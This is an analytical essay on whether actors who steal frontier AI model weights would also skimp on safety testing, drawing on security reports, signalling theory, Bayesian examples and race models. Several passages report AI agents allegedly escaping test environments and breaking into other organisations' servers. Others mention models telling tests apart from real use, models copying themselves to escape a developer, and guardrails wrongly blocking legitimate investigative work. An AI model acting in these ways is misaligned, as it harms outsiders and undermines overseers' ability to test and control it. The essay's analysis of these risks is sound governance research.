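# Whether willingness to steal AI models signals willingness to cut safety corners

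## What stealing an AI model means, and which safety work could be skipped

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts billions of them until the model gives useful answers, and anyone who has the trained weights can run the model and alter it. OpenAI, Anthropic and some other developers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Weight theft means copying a developer's weights without permission, by breaking into its systems or through an insider. Whether the thief would also run its copy carelessly is a separate and disputed question, though people who worry about weight theft often assume it would. Answering it requires knowing what the thief gets and which safety work it could skip, since safety work on a model includes several different jobs, some of which protect the operator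 (whoever runs the model) and some of which protect other people.

### What a thief gains and what it still lacks

The weights are very large matrices, stored mostly in data centres. In *Security*, a talk on protecting such sites, Thiergart (2025) noted that some copies were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice.

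Stealing a model is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training it. Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, discussed these costs with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Estimates at that time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, not counting talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Those prices are two years old and are given here only to show how much more it costs to train a model than to use one. The thief also avoids collecting training data and doing the research behind the training method. Nevo thought that a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

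He granted that the thief would still need some computing power, people who understand machine learning, and perhaps details of the model's architecture, which one can't always infer from the weights. He called all this "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That seems right for somebody who wants to ask the model a few dangerous questions, but less so for a government that wants thousands of copies running day and night, because that takes a data centre full of specialised chips.

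Other gaps matter more for safety than for use. A file of weights doesn't include the developer's notes on how the model misbehaved during training and what fixed it, or the software that monitors the model in use. An intruder could try to steal these too, but it would have to find them, and it would still lack the staff who remember the problems and fixes.

As Nevo pointed out, the developer cannot monitor a model that runs on the thief's own machines, and the thief can remove its trained-in refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. The theft itself removes the developer's filters and account bans, whatever the thief's attitude to safety. But the copy will still refuse much of what the original refused unless the thief chooses to change that.

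### Acts that resemble weight theft

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. The copier gets those outputs by querying the original, much as a customer would, and doesn't take the weights. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) summarises a note of 20 November 2026 in which OpenAI warned that the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. How much the copy learns depends partly on which outputs the copier sees. OpenAI trained two versions of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The version that saw the teacher's exact reasoning usually did better at first than the version that saw only summaries, but after further training it kept its lead only at the largest computing budget that OpenAI tried. Whether unauthorised distillation is theft is contested,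 but doing it successfully requires the ability to train a model, which stealing weights does not.

An employee who steals trade secrets may take designs, plans or training methods without taking a model. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design, and she considered algorithmic secrets harder to guard than weights because a few lines of code can be enough to reveal one. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

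Anyone may download an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and run it on private hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how users can strip the safety constraints from such models without the developer seeing. People who download these models are in much the same technical position as thieves, but they haven't stolen anything. They are a useful comparison because, if they were just as careless about safety, it would be hard to blame a thief's carelessness on character.

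### The separate jobs within "safety"

"Cutting safety corners" can mean neglecting any of the following.

| Activity | What it involves | Whom it chiefly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model, such as refusals, filters and account bans | Other people, whom a user might harm |
| Control testing | Checking that a model does what its operator intends and stays within the limits the operator sets | The operator, and also outsiders if the model can reach their systems |
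| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Finding out whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon | Other people, if the operator acts on the result; the operator learns what it has |
| Secure storage | Keeping the weights away from thieves | The operator's advantage, and anyone whom the next holder might harm |
| Staged release | Opening a model to a few users first and to more as problems come to light | Users and the public, and the operator's reputation |
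| Reporting of incidents | Telling affected parties, authorities or other developers what went wrong | Other people, almost entirely |

Dropping misuse safeguards is weaker evidence of recklessness than it looks. Refusals exist because a company sells its model to millions of strangers. An operator with a small, vetted staff has less use for them, and they can get in the way of legitimate work. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation, but CBS News reports that the guardrails on Anthropic's closed models misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

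An operator has more of its own interests at stake in control testing than in other safety work. Thiergart urged AI companies to treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat, since a model with the wrong aims might try to take over resources it was never meant to have. But the operator isn't always the first to be harmed. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its autonomous agents had escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' internal systems. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that the case file mentions at least 80 incidents. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety, and says that it investigated the Hugging Face break-in thoroughly and has since strengthened its monitoring. If the allegations are true, poor control harmed outsiders first, and OpenAI faced consequences later, in court.

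Tests for dangerous capabilities protect people only if someone acts on the results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. It also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, as models more often distinguish a test from real use. A diligent operator can therefore wrongly conclude that a model is safe, so a bad outcome would not by itself prove that anyone had skipped safety work.

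Any comparison of thieves with developers has to start from how developers actually behave, and a developer whose model is stolen may have neglected to secure it. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had complained for years about lax controls. Those employees believed that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information with relative ease. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The article also cites two people who said the company has begun to change course, with a senior executive moving a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

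Staged release hardly applies to an operator that uses a model in secret, because the operator doesn't release it. Reporting does apply, and it helps others protect themselves. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Notion, which makes workplace software, learned on 2 November 2026 of a breach at one of its AI suppliers, cut the connection and deleted its data there. Without a warning, Notion would have had no reason to do either.

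The law requires little of this work so far. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. They describe most risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements. Cutting a corner therefore usually means that an operator does less than the more careful developers do or promise.

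### Who could steal a frontier model

Insiders could leak a model's weights. Nevo imagined a company where 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each one can be trusted. If the employees decide independently, the probability that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of at least one leak. The 98 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the example shows why broad access is dangerous even among trusted colleagues.

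Nevo's team at RAND sorted defences into five security levels by how capable an attacker they would hold off. In Thiergart's summary, level 1 can stop amateurs, level 3 can stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state's hackers have made their priority target. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or getting solidly to level 3. That was one expert's estimate, and some developers have worked on their security since, but it explains why states with large intelligence services are the usual concern. Such states also have advantages that gangs lack. China requires researchers and organisations with any presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, and Nevo said the government passes them to its offensive hacking units. A large state is also more likely than a gang to own the computing power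 needed to use a stolen model heavily.

### What is on record

As of late November 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a finished frontier model's weights. The nearest recent case is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for businesses, that also reached Notion. Intruders misused internal credentials in early October, and on 9 November Fireworks confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, goes further and lists unfinished model weights among the stolen data.

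Even on that reading, the case is weak evidence of how a thief would handle a frontier model. The weights belonged to a few business customers and were incomplete. The attackers were criminals after money, and 杨 says they aimed to steal and resell access tokens, the digital keys to hosted models. Greig describes the breach as part of a wave of such hijackings, some of which ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Reselling access leaves the weights and the developer's safeguards where they are. The July intrusion at Hugging Face isn't a clear example of model theft either, since Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists internal datasets and credentials as what was accessed.

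The lack of reported thefts is poor evidence that none has happened. Nevo described the SolarWinds operation, which analysts attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The hackers used a software update to plant backdoors in 18,000 organisations, picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, and went undetected for roughly 14 months. Much of what they copied is still not public. An intelligence service that capable could be running a stolen model now. The thieves who are discovered will also tend to be the careless ones, or those who sell or publish what they took, so the first confirmed case might well make thieves in general look more careless than they are.

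No outsider has watched a thief decide which tests to run on a stolen frontier model, so the evidence has to come from formal models of technology races, earlier thefts of other technologies, research on people who break rules, and developers whom rivals accuse of copying by distillation. The accused developers are useful as evidence because some of them release their models, which outsiders can then test.

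## The argument from theft to carelessness

People who expect thieves to be careless with AI models usually mention it in passing, while recommending better security. The closest to a standard statement is in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance at the research group GovAI. They believed that mistakes in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could match people at most mental work, could cause human extinction, so developers ought to be extremely cautious. They argued that protecting those developers would make it less likely that "incautious actors hacking other groups" built AGI.

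Ladish and Heim write that a state might steal a model for its military uses, for its commercial value, or out of fear that a rival will get AGI first. Only the fear of a rival has much bearing on how carefully the state would treat the model. The quoted phrase is also a weaker claim than the selection argument, in which thieves are disproportionately careless. Ladish and Heim's case for better security requires only that a few of the actors able to steal a model are incautious, because security would keep the model from those few.

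Other writers build the thief's character or aims into the description. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, want strong security around weights so that "reckless actors cannot steal and deploy unsafe AI systems". In a scenario about stolen weights in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), the hackers are malicious actors or states that want to become global superpowers, and such states are racing by definition. Discussions of AI strategy often divide everyone who might build powerful AI into cautious actors, who take seriously the danger that a model will pursue aims of its own, and incautious ones, who don't. That division is useful for asking what happens if a model passes from one group to the other, but it doesn't show which group a thief belongs to.

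Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy, has raised a slightly different worry, that states with very bad values would retrain a stolen model to suit themselves. In an interview excerpted in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), compiled by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that almost every story he could tell of AI going well included no "evil person" stealing the weights. But a state with bad values may still be careful. Guest and colleagues point out that a malicious owner benefits from a model that reliably does what its owner intends, and would be less willing to use one prone to catastrophic accidents. A government planning mass surveillance might therefore drop every misuse safeguard and still do thorough control testing.

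The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) says that malicious actors with stolen weights would escape the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that now encourage companies to deploy models safely. The claim is about malicious actors, but a well-meaning thief running a model in secret would escape most of the same constraints, so the reason does not depend on temperament. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage and make races worse. If that is right, the victim would also be under pressure and might be the one to cut its testing short.

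### The premises

Written out in full, the selection argument runs as follows.

1. An actor that steals a model shows that it is racing.
2. It also shows that it tolerates risk.
3. Actors that race and tolerate risk skimp on testing.
4. So actors that steal models skimp on testing.

Premise 1 is doubtful because an actor might steal a model as a hedge, without planning to win anything. Premise 2 depends on what "risk" means. A government that steals a model accepts the risk that the victim will catch its hackers, leading to expulsions or sanctions. It might still be unwilling to accept the risk that the model will misbehave on the government's own networks. The argument works only if people and organisations have a general appetite for risk that affects both decisions, and whether they do is an empirical question.

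Premise 3 also requires both time pressure and risk tolerance. A racing actor that hates accidents might keep its tests and save time elsewhere. A risk-tolerant actor under no time pressure might still test because testing makes the model more useful. "Testing" here mostly means control testing, since a thief may drop misuse safeguards just because it has no use for them.

Each premise describes a tendency, and chaining tendencies weakens the inference. Suppose that 70 per cent of thieves are racing and that 70 per cent of racing actors skimp on testing. If thieves who race behave like other racers, about 49 per cent of thieves both race and skimp. Other thieves may skimp for different reasons. If few do, and half of honest developers skimp too, an observer learns almost nothing about a developer's testing from knowing that it stole its model.

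Someone who rejects the selection argument altogether could still expect thieves to be careless, because the constraints that Bengio and colleagues describe lead to that conclusion without any of premises 1 to 3. Even a patient, risk-averse thief that isn't racing anybody would have no customers to lose and no regulator to answer to.

### Disposition, position and circumstance

A thief's carelessness could therefore have three causes: disposition, position and circumstance. Disposition is its attitude to risk, which it had before the theft and will have afterwards. Position is its place in the race, since a thief that is behind may feel it has no time for months of testing. Circumstance covers the conditions that theft creates, such as secrecy, the lack of the original developer's notes and staff, and freedom from the pressures on a well-known company.

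The three causes would lead to different behaviour. If disposition is the cause, the thief should be just as careless with a model it trained itself, and should stay careless after it catches up. If position is the cause, an honest developer that is behind should cut the same corners, and both should become more careful once they draw level with the leader or stop caring about the race. If circumstance is the cause, a cautious organisation running the same weights in secret, without the developer's notes, should also grow lax. People who download open-weight models are only a partial comparison, because many of them work openly and under the law.

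The causes also differ in when they start to matter. A state that tries to steal a model and fails has still shown that it is willing to steal, with whatever that implies about its disposition or position. But it has no stolen model to run in secret, so circumstance doesn't apply. If circumstance explains most of the link between theft and carelessness, then failed attempts are weak evidence of how the same state treats the models it builds at home, and *willingness* to steal is a poor signal even though successful thieves are dangerous.

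Observers may be too quick to attribute a theft to the thief's disposition. Jack Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, summarises the biases that Jervis, a political scientist, found in how governments judge one another. Leaders tend to overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm it does, and to underestimate how far it is reacting to their own moves. An American official might therefore attribute a Chinese theft to recklessness when the thief considered it a response to American chip controls or to a rival's sudden lead. This bias is a reason to check the inference from theft to carelessness, though some opponents really are reckless.

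### What covert conduct can reveal

Observers can't see a thief's attitude to risk, so they have to infer it from what the thief does. *Signaling Games* (2007) describes the standard setting, in which a player with private information, which economists call its "type", acts, and an uninformed player draws conclusions from the action before responding. In Michael Spence's model of education, an early example, employers can't see ability directly, but a degree is evidence of ability if able workers find it easier to get than other workers do. Employers would learn nothing about ability from a degree that everybody found equally easy to get, even if it taught something useful.

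Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence that a government can give about itself. In Snyder's account, signals are indications of intention that are easy to give, while indices are conduct that would require too much sacrifice to fake, or that is too much a part of the actor's make-up to fake. A promise to test an AI model before using it is a signal, because a government with no plan to do so can make the same promise. If the government had hired 200 engineers to do the testing before any outsider was looking, that would be closer to an index.

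Covert theft can't be a signal in this sense, because the thief hopes nobody will see it. If it reveals anything about the thief's care, it does so as an index. That strengthens it as evidence, since the thief isn't performing for an audience. But even sincere conduct may not separate the careful from the careless. As with Spence's degree, theft has to be easier for one type than for the other. Breaking into a data centre takes much the same tools and money whether or not the intruder plans to test the model it steals. Theft therefore separates the types only if careful actors are more often put off, perhaps because they worry more about exposure or take other people's rules more seriously.

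### How far a theft should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. In odds form it reads:

odds of careless to careful after the theft = odds before the theft × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability that a careless actor steals divided by the probability that a careful one does. As an invented example, suppose that an observer starts with even odds that an actor is careless, and that 60 per cent of careless actors and 20 per cent of careful ones would steal a model. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so a theft moves the odds to 3 to 1 and raises the probability that the actor is careless from 50 to 75 per cent. If instead 90 per cent of careless actors and 80 per cent of careful ones would steal, the ratio is 1.125 and the probability rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. Most thieves are careless in both cases, but theft is much weaker evidence of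 carelessness in the second.

The probability that a thief is careless depends as much on the starting odds as on the likelihood ratio. If there is one careless actor for every four careful ones, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds of carelessness to 3 to 4, so a thief still has a 57 per cent chance of being careful.

Careful organisations may succeed more often when they try to steal a model, because they plan better. If 10 per cent of attempts by careless organisations succeed and 30 per cent of attempts by careful ones do, an observer who knows only that a theft succeeded should multiply each group's rate of attempts by its rate of success.

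| Invented case, starting from even odds | Careless actors who end up with a model | Careful actors who end up with a model | Chance that a thief is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of careless and 20% of careful actors try; all succeed | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 90% and 80% try; all succeed | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| 60% and 20% try; 10% and 30% of attempts succeed | 6% | 6% | 50% |
| 90% and 80% try; 10% and 30% of attempts succeed | 9% | 24% | 27% |
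| 40% and 5% try; 10% and 30% of attempts succeed | 4% | 1.5% | 73% |

In the third row, the difference in skill exactly cancels the difference in willingness, so a successful theft is no evidence either way about whether the actor is careful. In the fourth, it is evidence that the actor is careful. Both results depend on the numbers chosen, so the dispute is over which row's numbers are most realistic.

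#### If most capable states spy

The 90 and 80 per cent in the second row represent the view that nearly every state able to steal a frontier model would do so. The motive is widespread. Ladish and Heim say that many states, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel, behave as if AI could improve their strategic weapons. They also cite a report that Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. On the readiness to break into other people's devices, they say that agencies in dozens of countries have used Pegasus, a spying tool that could take full control of an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything.

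Use of Pegasus is only a rough guide to a government's willingness to steal technology. Its buyers wanted to read people's messages, and a government that spies on dissidents or suspected terrorists may still hesitate to steal a foreign company's designs. Better evidence would come from countries with strict regulators for nuclear power, aviation or medicines. If many of their intelligence services have also stolen technology, that would show that a government can steal and still be careful about safety at home. If they had the means to steal but didn't, that would support the selection argument. Neither the drone thefts nor the use of Pegasus tests this, because neither comes with a comparison of the states' safety records. It is plausible that careful states steal about as often as careless ones, but both that claim and the 80 per cent figure are still guesses.

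Theft probably distinguishes companies from one another better than it distinguishes states. Spies steal secrets as part of their job, with their government's authority. A company that hacks a competitor is usually committing a crime under its own country's law, and its managers could go to prison. If few companies are willing to do that, the ones that are may well be unusual in other ways. Comparing a thieving state with Anthropic or Google mixes up the effect of stealing with the effect of being a government, so an observer should compare a thieving state with other states and a thieving company with other companies.

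#### If hard thefts need disciplined organisations

The case for a skill filter starts from how hard the best-protected models would be to steal. Karnofsky argued that a really hard task gives people chances to botch it, and that a state might fail several times before succeeding. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that regulators approve frontier models in advance, reports RAND's finding that even large investments in security may not stop the best-resourced attackers. So if developers invest heavily, the thieves who still get through should mostly be large, patient organisations with trained staff. These organisations could also have habits that make for good testing, such as written procedures and rehearsals.

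The difficulty of theft filters out undisciplined attackers only where the defences are good. Ladish and Heim describe the 2020 hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts, probably by teenagers who tricked a few employees into giving up their credentials. They also mention early hints that teenagers were behind the Lapsus$ group's theft of data from the chip designer Nvidia. Both attacks needed few resources. A developer whose weights could be stolen by similar attackers can't assume that whoever has them is disciplined.

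A long intrusion takes discipline, but that discipline belongs to the hackers, who may hand the stolen model to a different agency, where engineers will decide what to test. A state can have an excellent hacking unit and a hurried AI programme. The hackers' patience is good evidence of careful testing only if both groups answer to the same people or share the same habits, and the theft itself doesn't show that they do.

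Better security could also change who tries. Karnofsky said that after improvements a state could still steal a model, but would have to "take more risks", spend more money and wait longer. If the extra risk deters careful actors more than careless ones, an attempt becomes stronger evidence of carelessness. In the example in the last row of the table, the share of careless actors who try falls from 60 to 40 per cent and the share of careful ones falls from 20 to 5 per cent, while the success rates stay the same. The chance that a successful thief is careless then rises from 50 to 73 per cent. Harder targets therefore favour both skilled thieves and daring ones. Which effect is larger would depend on whether the new defences mainly raise the difficulty of the theft or the penalty for being caught.

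Careless thieves are also more likely to be discovered. In the third row, successful thieves are evenly split between careless and careful. If victims discover half of the successful careless thefts and a quarter of the careful ones, the chance that a *known* thief is careless rises to 67 per cent.

### A selection effect without bad character

According to the selection argument, a thief is careless because of the kind of actor it is. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the wrong actors can end up taking a dangerous step even if all the actors are well-meaning and equally sensible. In its scenario, several actors can each do something that would affect everybody. Each one estimates, with some error, how good or bad the result would be, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. One overly optimistic estimate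 is enough for the thing to happen, so it happens too often.

Their examples include Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. This could have happened even if Austin was no more reckless than his neighbours, because he may simply have underestimated the danger of rabbits more than they did.

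Let *V* be the true value of the action, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an actor's error in estimating *V* is at most *x*. An actor wrongly judges a harmful action worthwhile when this error exceeds −*V*, which has probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If *N* actors make independent errors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the action is bad, with *V* = −1, and errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each actor alone would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the probability that all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent, so at least one goes ahead about 58 per cent of the time, and with ten, about 82 per cent of the time. An observer who met only the actors who go ahead would think them reckless, because they have on average overrated the action by about 1.5 standard deviations,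 although the group as a whole has no bias towards optimism.

How well this fits the theft of a model depends partly on what the thief wants. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good, and few spies would claim that motive. An insider who leaks weights because she thinks the public should have them fits much better. The paper describes a similar case, in which the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb.

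The problem also affects selfish actors, because the winner's curse works in the same way. Each bidder at an auction estimates what an object is worth to them, and the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay. Likewise, a selfish thief could be the actor that most overestimates what it will gain from the theft. But it might have overestimated the model's usefulness or underestimated the chance of being caught, neither of which concerns the danger of running the model. If a thief's total error is the sum of those two mistakes and a misjudgement of the danger, all independent and equally variable, then on average only a third of its excess optimism is about danger.

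The model also assumes that the action is worth the same whoever takes it, which fits theft badly. A stolen frontier model is worth a great deal to a laggard and almost nothing to a company that already has a better one. Who steals will therefore depend heavily on their position and less on errors of judgement. The errors must also be at least partly independent. If every intelligence service relies on the same published research and makes the same mistake, five actors are no more likely than one to go wrong, and the figure is 16 per cent again.

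The curse fits better when several actors hold the same weights and each must decide whether to give the model wide access to computers or release it to the public. If the model escaped control, the harm could spread well beyond the actor running it. Each theft adds to the number of actors who can make this decision, and the one least worried about the risk will tend to go first. Guest and colleagues recommend strong security partly to keep that number small. They also describe a "dangerous valley", where a model is safe enough for its owner to profit from deploying it but too dangerous for society as a whole. An owner in this position can have an ordinary character, judge the risk correctly and still deploy the model, because other people bear most of the risk.

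Actors who understand the curse can correct for it. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, true values and errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor that knows it is one of four should then act only if its estimate is above 1, while a lone actor could act on any estimate above zero. They also suggest deferring to laws and customs where those would prevent the problem. A thief has already broken at least one law, but it could still discount its own optimism before deciding whether to switch the model on.

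## Whether theft shows that the thief is racing

In premise 1 of the selection argument, racing means trying to reach some level of AI before a rival does and giving up other things for speed. A thief may be racing in this sense, but several likely motives for stealing a model involve no deadline, and an observer who knows only that a theft happened can't tell which motive the thief had.

### Why anyone would steal a model

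In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, informal post on threats to AI developers, Banerjee considers seven possible motives and is sceptical about some of them. Overtaking the leader fits premise 1 best. A thief that copies the leader's best model has at most drawn level, and the leader is probably already training the next one. To get ahead, the thief has to use the model for its own AI research. Banerjee imagines a future, unreleased OpenAI model that makes AI research go five times faster, and thinks a lagging country could steal it and leapfrog its rivals.

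But OpenAI would be using the same model. If the model makes research five times faster on both sides, the thief needs another advantage, such as more chips, better researchers or fewer checks. Dropping checks is the quickest of these to arrange. So a thief that wants to overtake has a reason to hurry and a temptation to skip checks, and premise 1 is right about such thieves.

However, a thief can want faster research without wanting to win. A country with a small AI industry might steal a model to stop falling further behind. The country would still be in some hurry, because the model loses its value as a research tool once everyone can buy a better one. It would also have a reason to do some control testing, since a model that quietly did bad research would waste the time the country hoped to save.

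A follower is content to have roughly what the leader has, later and for less money, but stealing a model may save it less than it expects. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which developers stop making training runs bigger and instead use a hundred times more computing power to answer questions. Theft would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-scale model, a cost that was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and if it were used as widely as leading models are, running it would cost much more than training it.

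Suppose a model costs $200 million to train and $2 billion a year to run on a commercial scale. A thief that runs it on that scale saves about 9 per cent of the first year's total cost. A thief that spends only $2 million on running it saves 99 per cent. On these invented figures, the financial case for theft is strongest for somebody who wants to study the model, keep it or ask it a few dangerous questions. Racers may still steal to save months rather than money. Ord's point also depends on how developers use their computing power. If they use it for training, the result is in the weights, and the thief gets it without paying for the training.

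Followers have little reason to hurry. They can leave some of the testing to others by waiting to see what problems the original developer and its customers report. They are also unlikely to sell public access to the stolen model. Banerjee argues that a thief without huge numbers of chips couldn't match the developer's prices, and that the developer could recognise its own model, for instance by training it to respond to a secret passphrase. A follower would more plausibly use the model inside its own ministries and companies, where it would suffer much of the harm from any failure.

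A government might also steal a model to find out what its rival can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. It ranks stealing weights as a more serious escalation than spying on developers' messages, a less serious one than openly attacking data centres, and equal to covertly spoiling a training run. A government that stole weights at that point could be trying to stop somebody else from winning. For example, it might examine the stolen model to judge whether its rival was close enough to dominance to justify sabotage. It would want an answer within weeks, but it would have stolen the model specifically to test it. It would probably concentrate on dangerous capabilities, and if it kept the model on isolated machines, it would need less control testing than a state that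 was giving the model real work.

Banerjee doesn't list holding a model in reserve, which a government might do in case a foreign company cuts off its access or a rival suddenly pulls ahead. Because the government has no immediate use for the model, it has no pressing reason to either skip tests or run them. A cautious government would test the model while it had time, but a complacent one would store it untested and discover its faults in an emergency.

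Thieves who want a model for misuse need not be racing anyone, and they vary a great deal. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, weapons development and bioterrorism. A government can build a surveillance system over several years and has its own reasons to do control testing. A terrorist group that needs a model for one attack cares much less about how the model behaves afterwards.

A thief that plans to sell the weights has to do so before they go out of date, and has no reason to do control testing because it won't be running the model. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay $100 million or more, then doubts it, partly because free open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind. He assumes that the only countries willing to buy would be those racing towards AGI. In that case the buyer is the one racing, and an observer who wanted to know how the model would be treated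 would have to look at the buyer rather than the thief.

Banerjee's list also includes activists who publish a model because they think everyone should have it. They aren't racing, but they give up control over how other people test it. His remaining case, a model that copies itself to escape its developer, isn't evidence about how human thieves behave.

Some of these motives are much more likely than others for the states best able to steal, so we can't just count them. Research is probably an important motive for such states, and it will become more important if models get better at research. But an observer can learn something from which model was stolen. Banerjee thinks most of the value for a racing state is in unreleased models. A thief that takes an unreleased research model, along with the code used to train it, looks much more like a racer than one that takes a model already on sale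 to the public. Even that theft wouldn't prove the thief is racing, because a government trying to measure its rival's progress would want the unreleased model too.

### Stealing instead of racing

People who doubt premise 1 can argue that some thieves aren't racing, and even that being able to steal makes racing less necessary. A government races because it fears that a rival will get powerful AI first and keep it to itself. If the government is confident that it could copy the rival's model within a few weeks, it has much less reason to fear coming second. It can spend less on its own programme and take its time over safety, relying on its hackers if the rival gets there first. Coming first is also less valuable to the rival, because its lead won't last.

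A little algebra shows how strong the effect could be. Let *W* be the value to a state of winning alone, *L* the value of losing, and *P* the value of both states having the same model. Let *q* be the probability that the loser successfully steals from the winner. Without theft, the gain from winning instead of losing is *W* − *L*. With theft, it is

[*qP* + (1 − *q*)*W*] − [*qP* + (1 − *q*)*L*] = (1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*)

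If *q* is 0.6, the advantage of winning over losing is only 40 per cent of what it was before. A state should then accept less danger in order to win.

Protecting the weights would keep them from reckless thieves, but it would also give every developer and government more reason to hurry. If stronger defences cut *q* from 0.6 to 0.2, the gain from winning would rise from 40 to 80 per cent of its original value, so the incentive to race would double. This is only one effect among several, and it doesn't show that better security would be harmful overall.

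The weakest part of the argument is the algebra's assumption that the race ends once both states have the same model. The thief can use the model to speed up its own research, and the victim, having lost its lead, can speed up in response. The race would then continue with the two states closer together, and formal models of races differ on whether safety improves when a laggard catches up.

The value of *P* may also differ between the two states. A country that has the weights but few chips doesn't really have parity, for the reason Ord gives. If it expects to lose the contest over chips, stealing the model won't do much to reassure it.

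Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that AI progress becomes ten times faster once AI systems do AI research without human help. An eight-week-old copy of a model would then be behind by about 80 weeks of progress at today's pace, or a year and a half. A government that expected this acceleration would find little reassurance in being able to steal the model two months late. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that in such a race, officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

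The insurance argument is stronger if a government can count on being able to steal later. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security good enough to stop a superpower is implausible, partly because it would take years of extreme effort and drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. Banerjee is less sure that a government could steal later. He thinks developers would tighten their defences after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many. A government that expected only one chance could steal early and have a model that soon went out of date, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

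A government that is relaxed because it can steal a model later has no need to steal one today. If it does steal one, it has decided to keep a copy in storage, fears that the opportunity is about to disappear, or now wants to use the model. The last of these is what we would expect if premise 1 is true. So the claim that theft can replace racing better describes a state with hackers waiting inside a developer's network than one that has already taken the weights.

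### Hedging in nuclear history

Hedging here means acquiring the option to use a technology, as insurance, without committing to use it or to win a race. The idea comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite tried to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never emerged. Part of Levite's answer was "nuclear hedging", a national strategy between pursuing the bomb and rolling back a weapons programme.

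The political scientist Vipin Narang (2022), in *Seeking the Bomb*, made the definition more precise. A hedging state develops the option of building a bomb but intentionally refrains from actively developing one, so that it could build one more easily if it later decided to. Asked whether it wants nuclear weapons, it would answer "maybe". Narang distinguishes three kinds of hedging:

- Technical hedging is a by-product of civilian nuclear power. The state could use its facilities for a weapons programme, but only people on the fringes of its politics or armed forces want one. Brazil and Argentina were in this position for many years.
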